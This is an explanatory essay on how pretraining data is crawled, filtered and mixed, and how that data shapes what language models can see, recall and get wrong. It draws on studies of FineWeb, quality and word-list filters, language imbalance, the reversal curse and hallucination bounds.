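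Text-only models can write programs that draw scenes, and researchers have used such drawings to train vision systems that then worked on real photographs. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite this work by others as a sign that models learn something about the visual world from text, and they tried to find out which text is responsible.

Researchers pretrained many small language models on different mixtures of text, usually 30 billion tokens each. They then connected each model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use, and trained all of them on the same images and questions. Any consistent difference in how well the models answered questions about pictures would therefore come from the text.

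Text that describes what things look like was useful only in small amounts. Beyond that, adding more made little difference. But scores kept rising as the share of code, mathematics and science increased, up to about 75% of the text. In a search over 24 mixtures, the best contained about 60% of this reasoning text and 15% visual description. (The two categories can overlap.)

The gains were largest on questions that require reasoning, such as counting objects, judging positions in space and solving scientific problems from diagrams. They appeared with each of three image encoders. Han and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures because the steps are much the same. Once the encoder has supplied the positions of the cups on a table, finding the leftmost one is like sorting a list.

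Perception itself depended more on the image encoder and on training with pictures. When Han and colleagues removed the picture questions used to train perception, scores fell most on reading text and charts in images and on general questions about what a picture shows. No specialised kind of text consistently improved perception, although a broad sample of web pages did best.

The mixtures had modest effects in the search, where the best averaged 32.7% and the worst 30.7%. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some picture questions without using the picture, so better guessing from the wording may account for some of the improvement.

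### People born blind

People who have been blind since birth offer a comparison with language models, since they must learn much of what they know about appearance from what others say and write. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind and sighted people both understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

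Blind people's knowledge of particular things has more gaps. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults born blind with two groups of sighted adults. Blind and sighted people agreed that bears and cows are smaller than elephants and rhinos, but only the sighted ones also ranked cows below bears in size, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. That paper also describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Similarly, language models often answer a direct question correctly but don't use the same fact elsewhere.

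In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the research, blind and sighted people's knowledge of animals agrees on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Reporting bias may be part of the reason. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argued that the way sighted people talk doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. The structure of colour is easier to learn, because every mention of a ripe tomato or a red-hot stove adds a little evidence about it, whereas a rhino's colour is a separate fact that someone has to mention.

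There is some direct evidence that blind people rely more on language than sighted people do. *Embodied language of emotions* compared word statistics from Italian text with the body parts that Italian speakers associate with each emotion. The correlation was 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people.

Unlike text-only models, blind people can learn the shape of a banana by holding it, and they can ask questions. So their success with shape and size doesn't show that language alone is enough to learn either. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people differed most from sighted people when describing animals, and gestured as often as sighted people did for things people handle. Colour is the fairest basis for comparing blind people with language models, because only sight detects it.

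Large models read far more than any person does, so a fact that people mention too rarely for a blind listener to learn may still appear thousands of times in a training corpus. PaLM, which was trained without images, usually got the typical colours of objects right. More reading is less likely to help a model learn about movement. A cyclist who writes about riding round a bend can describe leaning into it, but usually couldn't state how far to lean or when to start straightening up.

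## How web pages are selected for training

Even if a cyclist writes down everything that can be put into words about riding round a bend and posts it on a personal website, the page may never end up in a model's training data. A crawler may miss it, its host may forbid copying, or a filtering program may discard it as repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language.

Companies that train the leading models rarely describe in detail how they select web pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did so for its FineWeb corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team turned 96 snapshots of the web into 15 trillion tokens of English text, and how they tested their choices by training small models on different versions of the data.

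### What the crawler collects

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Many corpora, including FineWeb, start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying parts of the web since 2007. In two weeks of April 2026, Common Crawl (2026) collected 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). About 30% of the pages were at addresses it had never visited. Some AI companies also run their own crawlers.

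Web crawls collect a nonrandom sample of what people write. A crawler that relies on links has trouble finding pages that nobody links to, and it can't read private messages or most posts behind a login. It also limits its visits to avoid overloading websites. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented. A crawl may therefore include every page of a small site but omit most of a large newspaper's archive.

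Site owners can also ask crawlers not to visit some or all of their pages, through a file called robots.txt. The file can set different rules for different crawlers, so a newspaper can allow search engines but disallow OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, as many news publishers now do. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl obeys it. Disallowing a crawler doesn't by itself delete the copies it has already made. FineWeb includes snapshots from as far back as 2013, so it can contain pages from sites that have since disallowed crawling.

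The effect on a corpus depends on which websites refuse to let their pages be copied. A publisher that pays reporters has more to lose from free copying than a company that posts advertisements, so refusals probably remove careful reporting faster than they remove advertising. A rich AI company can pay to license some of the missing text, but the makers of a free corpus usually can't.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus, mostly in English, that contains only text in the public domain or under an open licence. Models trained on it did better than models trained on earlier corpora of this kind. But selecting text by copyright status also skews a corpus towards old books, because copyright usually lasts for decades after an author's death, and towards government documents and writing by people who choose open licences.

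### Languages in the crawl

Next, a program guesses the language of each page. Penedo and colleagues kept a page if the program's score for English was at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of pages passed, and it uses the other 60% to build a corpus in many languages.

These programs make mistakes that affect some writers more than others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million pages on which website creators describe themselves, and inferred the creators' interests, occupations and locations from the descriptions. They then ran ten filters over the sites and found that some language filters failed to recognize English from certain parts of the world.

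English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish, 0.7% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*). The table below compares slightly older page shares with each language's share of speakers worldwide, both taken from Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The last column divides the share of pages by the share of speakers.

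| Language | Share of crawled pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. Japanese has about twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

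Lack of internet access doesn't seem to explain why Arabic and Chinese have such small shares of pages. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) cites estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, that Arabic speakers make up 5.2% of internet users and Chinese speakers 19.4%. Both figures are higher than the languages' shares of all speakers, and several times higher than their shares of pages. Many of these people may write mainly in apps that crawlers can't enter, or use English or French when they write for websites. The crawler may also be missing pages. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts.

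Estimates of how much of the web is in English also differ. The survey company W3Techs puts it at 49.6% of websites. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, and tries to count multilingual sites properly. The samples and units differ, so this doesn't prove that Common Crawl overcollects English. But if the lower figure is roughly right for the whole web, much of the imbalance comes from crawling rather than from what people write. The crawl's own language shares are the right ones for predicting what a model will learn.

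In a language with few pages, one kind of publisher can supply a lot of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Russian and Chinese also have plenty of state media, but they have so many other pages that the shares are only 1.0% and 0.2%. Gaps in the crawl may account for some of these differences.

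### Near-copies

Websites copy each other, and crawlers visit the same page again and again. Removing the copies saves training time and makes models less likely to memorise passages. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues looked at every run of five words on a page. They computed 112 numerical fingerprints from these runs, in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group matched. If s is the overlap between the two pages' sets of five-word runs, each fingerprint matches with probability s, so

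chance of catching the pair = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% for pages that overlap by half, 77% for an overlap of three quarters, and almost 100% for an overlap of 90%.

The FineWeb paper first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the data with duplicates. To find out why, the paper compared two models trained on pages from a 2013 snapshot, one using the pages that were kept and the other using the pages that were deleted. The model trained on the deleted pages was better. The kept pages contained more advertisements, badly formatted text and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online for years, so the procedure found later copies of them and deleted the early ones, while spam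 pages from 2013 often had no later copy.

They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion and worked much better. As a side effect, a page that stays online unchanged can appear in the corpus dozens of times. The copies add no new evidence, just as 101 copies of one hint were no better than one. But the loss counts each copy separately, so a false date on a long-lived page influences the model's predictions more than a correct date on a page that soon disappeared.

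### Rules for good text

Developers then filter the text, sometimes with simple rules. When Google researchers built C4, an influential corpus, from a 2019 crawl, they deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and every page that contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the dummy text "lorem ipsum".

Penedo and colleagues tested such rules by training pairs of models with 1.7 billion weights and comparing their average scores on English tests of common sense and school knowledge. The punctuation rule helped most, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. They replaced it with three milder rules, which delete a page if

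- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, these filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They are good at catching menus and keyword lists, but they would also remove a lot of poetry.

Other filters are classifiers, programs that learn from examples which pages to keep. For a smaller corpus called FineWeb-Edu, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A program that needs less computing power learned to imitate the ratings and then scored all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

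Filtering improved scores substantially. After training on the same number of tokens, a model scored 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, the scores were 37% and 33%, respectively. Anyone who objects to filtering has to account for these gains. An unfiltered crawl isn't neutral either, because it gives the most weight to whoever posts the most, and a spam program can post more than any person.

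### How pass rates change a group's share

A filter can shrink a group's share of the corpus without mentioning the group. Suppose a group writes 100 out of 1,000 pages. A filter passes 30% of the group's pages and 50% of everyone else's. That leaves 30 pages from the group and 450 from the rest, so the group's share falls from 10% to

30 / (30 + 450) = 6.25%

If a second filter has the same pass rates, 9 and 225 pages remain, and the share is 3.8%. A page goes through many filters, so modest differences in the same direction can add up to a large one.

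Collecting more pages by the same process doesn't change the group's share. With 10,000 pages, the first filter leaves 300 from the group out of 4,800, which is again 6.25%. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argues that the size of a corpus doesn't guarantee its diversity. Some people have less access to the internet, some leave sites where others harass them, and filters then remove more of the writing of those who remain.

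A larger corpus does help in another way, because a model may learn something from 300 pages that it would not learn from 30. A model can learn a lot about a small group from a huge corpus and still write as the majority does when a prompt doesn't specify otherwise.

The last step is choosing the mixture, or how often training draws on each source. Developers can repeat some sources, use only part of others, or add text that a model wrote. According to Wilson and colleagues, about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens behind Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. In the example, using each of the group's 30 remaining pages 1.67 times on average would restore its share to 10%, but it wouldn't bring back the other 70 pages. If the 30 passed because they resembled everybody else's writing, repeating them makes the group look more like everybody else than it is.

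### Whose writing counts as good

Before a filter can select pages for quality, someone has to decide what the pages should be good for. FineWeb-Edu prompted Llama 3 to focus on knowledge at the level of grade school and middle school, partly to avoid favoring highly technical pages. Filtering raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. A clear explanation of how to get a deposit back from a landlord may score poorly, though some chatbot users will need it more than an explanation of the causes of the First World War.

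The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, which had the higher exam scores, were also better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. But those trained on ordinary FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and text from the abusive forum 4chan. Someone who wants a model to understand how people talk online might reasonably choose one trained on ordinary FineWeb, despite its lower exam scores.

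For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead used a classifier that kept pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a collection called WebText. WebText consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", or net votes, so Reddit votes influenced which other pages the classifier kept.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested this filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article highly if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. Its ratings also did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary awards. The paper calls the filter's standard a language ideology, a set of beliefs about whose use of language is proper. Choosing examples that came mostly from people with similar schooling was enough to produce this standard, even if nobody at OpenAI held such beliefs.

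A single word can lower a page's quality score. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) study a way of speaking among young people in Dutch cities, who call money *doekoe*, a word from a Surinamese language. They cite Gururangan and colleagues' results as evidence that quality filters disproportionately remove such varieties. No one seems to have measured this for Straattaal, but the mechanism is plausible. Some pipelines keep only pages that a simple model trained on Wikipedia can predict easily, and *doekoe* is unlikely to be common on Wikipedia.

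Lucy and colleagues found that some quality classifiers in effect select by topic. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes another that learned to prefer short texts because its examples of good text happened to be short. The paper argues that classifiers improve models mainly by discarding the worst pages, rather than because the remaining pages resemble the good examples. If that is right, developers could get much of the benefit by removing obvious junk, and would have less need to decide whose prose is best. I'd want to see the paper's explanation hold for more than a few classifiers before relying on it.

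### Word lists

C4's makers also deleted any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The filter ignored context, so it could delete a page of medical advice for the same word as a pornographic page. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

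In a newer audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters on sentences that mention people's gender or origin, taken from about 100,000 English documents in a 2024 crawl. The list of sexual words from C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

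The paper says these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, not all such sentences on the web. But then the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so the denominator is unclear. The comparison between groups is more informative than either number alone.

The other three filters don't show the same pattern. A list of slurs and a toxicity classifier from the open corpus Dolma both flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7% for the list, and 20.5% against 23.0% for the classifier). The fourth filter flagged almost nothing. The results are good evidence against one widely used word list, but they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often.

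The most extreme result is for Central America, where the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region or its people. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, only that each region analysed had at least 50 and all regions together had 9,975. Two other filters flagged 0.2% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences. Both percentages can come from whole numbers of sentences only if there were at least about 445, so the sample wasn't tiny. However, a word list flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, and it is hard to believe that 99% of ordinary sentences about Guatemala or Panama do. Many of the flagged sentences may have come from a few pornographic or advertising sites, in which case the figure would be weak evidence of how the list treats other writing about the region.

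Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. One example was a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general. It also rests on the judgments of only two students, who sometimes disagreed.

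One reason to remove abuse is that models trained without toxic text produce less unsafe output, though they also score lower on benchmarks. Stranisci and colleagues cite this finding from 2024 work by Shayne Longpre and others. Developers also sometimes remove a topic on purpose, as when they try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The loss of pages about warts or sex education is accidental, and a filter that took context into account could avoid many such losses. Running that filter on trillions of tokens would take more computation than using a word list.

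### Adding missing languages

Filters can only select from pages the crawler has found. In December 2024, Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English to send in website addresses. The crawler can start from these sites and follow their links to others. In 2026, Common Crawl also released a 109-language test for language-identification programs.

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to coordinate work on language data, according to the Associated Press article *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026). The group aims to reach more than three billion people within five years. A report from the foundation said that without such data, a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water".

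Languages differ in what kinds of text they lack. Persian makes up only 0.7% of crawled pages, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that this is still a great deal of text, including one cleaned corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. They think the more serious shortages are in text labelled by people for particular tasks, text from specialist fields, and text in varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. Another general crawl would do little to fill these gaps. For languages with hardly any pages, someone first has to record speakers, scan books or pay people to write.

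A cheaper option is for developers to translate English web pages into Chichewa, a language of Malawi, which could produce billions of tokens. A model trained on these translations might well learn to say that a woman's water has broken, but all it would learn about life in Malawi is what people had already written in English.

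## How training text becomes knowledge a model can recall

Even if a page about life in Malawi passes every filter, a model trained on it may not be able to answer questions about it. The model may process the page only once among trillions of tokens, and each training step changes the weights only slightly. Whether the model can later recall a fact from the page depends a lot on how often other pages repeat the fact, and also on how those pages word it and how someone asks about it.

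### Common and rare topics

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues compared how often models answered factual questions correctly with how many training documents mentioned the people or things in question. The two were strongly correlated. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a formula that covers model size as well. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. A program compared the titles, authors, dates and journals with library records, and a language model judged whether the references were relevant. This gave each model a score from 0 to 1 on each topic. For the 16 models in the main analysis, which had 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the best fit was

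score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of academic works on the topic in a public index. The table gives the formula's predicted scores for two of the topics.

| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.04 |
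| 405 billion weights | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger raises z by 1.48. A topic would need about 1,600 times as many works to raise z by the same amount. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, so other factors, such as differences in training, also matter a good deal.

Smith and colleagues couldn't see the models' training data, so S is only a stand-in for how much text on a topic the data contained. The task is also easier for large topics. A model asked to list ten works can choose from more than a million on climate change but only 32 on rural dropout prevention. Citation counts are better evidence. The works that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. Works with fewer citations appear in fewer reference lists, so the larger model seems to need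 less repetition to recall a work.

The smallest models mostly produced templates. A version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights gave nine references on political science, eight of which cited the same 1971 book with different publication years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on both, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

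### One fact in several wordings

A model that has read a fact many times in the same words may still be unable to answer questions about it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied this by training models on biographies of invented people, which let them control everything a model read about each person. When each person had only one biography, a model could learn to reproduce it but still fail at questions about the person. Further training on questions about other people in the set didn't fix this. When each person had several biographies that gave the same facts in different words and a different order, the model could answer.

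If a model sees someone's birthplace in only one biography, it can learn the birthplace as the continuation of one sentence. If several texts state the birthplace in different sentences, a model that connects it with the person's name has a lower loss. This is a reason to expect a model to learn more about a village from ten independent articles than from ten copies of one article.

Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model can store roughly two bits per weight, a figure Smith and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 16 billion bits. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, because there are 365 possibilities, so the model could store almost two billion birthdays if it stored nothing else, not even the names. Real models use their weights for much more than facts, but the estimate suggests that lack of room isn't the only reason they forget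 birthdays.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. To test storage, they gave 13 models the article's text up to the point where it states the fact, and had them either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article.

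By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. Rare facts were the main problem. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. When the model could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, its recall rose by about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and by 11 for the popular ones.

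Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The article text, typically about a hundred words, may also have contained clues. If a model worked out a rare fact from these clues without having stored it, Calderon and colleagues would have counted the fact as stored but not recalled. They tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, which limits this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

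Rewording the questions made no significant difference. This is consistent with the experiments on invented biographies, since other websites often restate what Wikipedia says in their own words. But it also means the high storage figures are little evidence of how well a model stores a fact that appears only on one personal website.

### Asking in the other direction

Two of Calderon and colleagues' four questions reversed the article's order. If the article said that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would ask where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer who B is, and named this the reversal curse. If the statement is in the prompt, however, a model can answer in either direction.

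The order matters because the training loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk therefore trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club. When the whole sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both names without having learned either prediction.

In current models, the gap between direct and reverse recall is smaller for well-known facts than in experiments with invented facts, because the training text usually states well-known facts in both orders. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With intermediate reasoning, the difference fell from 9 points to 2.

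Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. A simpler explanation is that a model that sees Oasis among the options only has to recall where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned.

### Birthdays the corpus never mentions

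When a base model can't recall a fact, it usually produces a plausible statement instead, which researchers call a hallucination if it is false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, for certain kinds of facts, a well-trained base model must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even if every statement in its corpus is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

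Their main example is birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the one we removed, so about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

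Nothing else in the corpus reveals these birthdays, so a model that names a date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If people ask about birthdays as often as texts mention them, the model will get about 20% of the answers wrong. The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2, w = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would err on only about 20% of the questions in the larger example, so the minimum there can't be much higher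 than 18%.

Facts that appear only once in the corpus matter because their number indicates how many other facts the corpus leaves out. A model may still remember these facts perfectly well. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements were about one million celebrities, about 95% of the people in the corpus would have their birthday mentioned only once.

### When the bound applies

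The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which no pattern connects. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out another person's. By contrast, a model can learn to compare two numbers it has never seen together, so the bound doesn't explain errors in arithmetic.

The model also has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it considers fairly likely and how often those statements occur in the source of its training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model produced these statements too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss.

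Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that the questions resemble the training data. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that, in simulations, hallucinations rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appear once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucinations.

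The bound doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that most academic publications appear in several places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so their argument doesn't explain why models invent references. The models that Smith and colleagues tested still invented many, and limited storage or failed recall seems a better explanation.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that goes beyond the statements in its corpus will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof keeps one of Kalai and Vempala's original assumptions, that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. A larger corpus doesn't change this result as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

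This assumption suits birthdays but not science, where known results make some new claims more likely than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under this assumption a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. The correct answers came from results published after the models' original training data ended. Models trained with a higher share of facts seen once consistently made more correct proposals. Reading many different facts once therefore seems to help a model where the facts follow patterns, although it doesn't help a model work out a stranger's birthday.

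### Declining to answer

"I don't know" doesn't count as an error in Kalai and colleagues' proof, so a model that always gave this answer would never hallucinate. But it would predict its corpus badly, because people who write about a birthday usually state the date, so its δ in the formula would be large. After pretraining, developers can accept a large δ and use post-training to teach the model to decline when it is unsure.

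Kalai and colleagues think that post-training hasn't solved the problem partly because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. They suggest telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses, for example, nine points. Guessing is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% confident, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. Their argument shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' actual guessing comes from developers' efforts to do well on them.

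Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience that measures guessing directly. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. In late 2025, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

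Gemini 3 Pro gave false answers to 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which doesn't mean that 88% of all its answers were false. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has a rate of 12/20, or 60%, but it gave false answers to only 12% of the questions. A model that answers 25 correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 4%, but it is much less useful to someone who needs answers. The rates of two models also cover different questions, because each includes only the ones that the model failed to answer correctly.

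Even so, such large differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models. Developers can also reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's lower rate came with no loss of accuracy.

### Countries and languages

If recall depends on repetition, models should know less about places that people write about less, and the available evidence supports this. *Whose Facts Count?* describes BLEnD, a 2024 test of knowledge about everyday life in 16 countries. Models did better on cultures with a larger presence online. CulturalBench, another 2024 test, found large gaps in what models knew about 45 countries. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Mazda Moayeri and others that found systematic differences between countries in models' factual recall.

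These studies tested models that are now about two years old, and larger models have probably reduced the gaps. But Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining gaps will be in the same topics, since adding capacity helps little with topics a model already recalls well, while rare topics need much more of it. Poor recall also does more harm if the model guesses. A model that answers correctly about Paris may give a confident false answer about a village that rarely appears in its training text.

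English dominates the crawled web, so to answer a question asked in Chichewa about photosynthesis, a model must use what it learned mostly from English. A question asked in English about a village in Malawi may require the opposite, because the only account of the village may be in Chichewa. General science is easier because many English pages explain a topic like photosynthesis in different ways, whereas a single Chichewa page about a village gives the model few chances to learn facts it could recall in any language.

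The reversal curse gives some reason to doubt that rare facts carry over reliably between languages, since a model can learn a fact in one form and fail to produce it in another. But rewording the questions about Wikipedia facts did not hurt performance. Translation changes a question much more than rewording does, so neither result settles the matter. A good way to test this would be to take facts that the corpus states in only one language and ask about each in several. Smith and colleagues used only English topics and references, and they warn that their formula might be quite different for languages with little training text.

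### What factual tests leave out

Tests of factual knowledge can hide these gaps. *Whose Facts Count?*, from September 2026, audits SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024 to measure how accurate models are. Each question has one answer that people can check against written sources. The audit classified the 15,401 web addresses given as sources:

| Source | Share of addresses |
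|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 39.6% |
| Other sources classed as English | 59.4% |
| Wikipedia in other languages | 1.0% |

These categories leave no place for non-English websites other than Wikipedia. The roughly 9,100 addresses in the second row are unlikely to have all been in English, so the audit may overstate the share of English. It also claims that every question requires English-language sources, although the score it gave every question means "primarily English; alternatives exist". The sources clearly lean heavily towards English, but the audit doesn't show that checking the answers requires English.

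The count of questions by country is more convincing. SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the total. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those are about when a municipality was founded. All 117 came from one contributor, according to the audit. The rest of the Global South has 234 questions, or 5.4% of the test. A model could get all 234 wrong and still score almost 95%. A model that learned a list of the founding dates of Colombian municipalities could gain up to 2.7 percentage points without learning anything else about Colombia.

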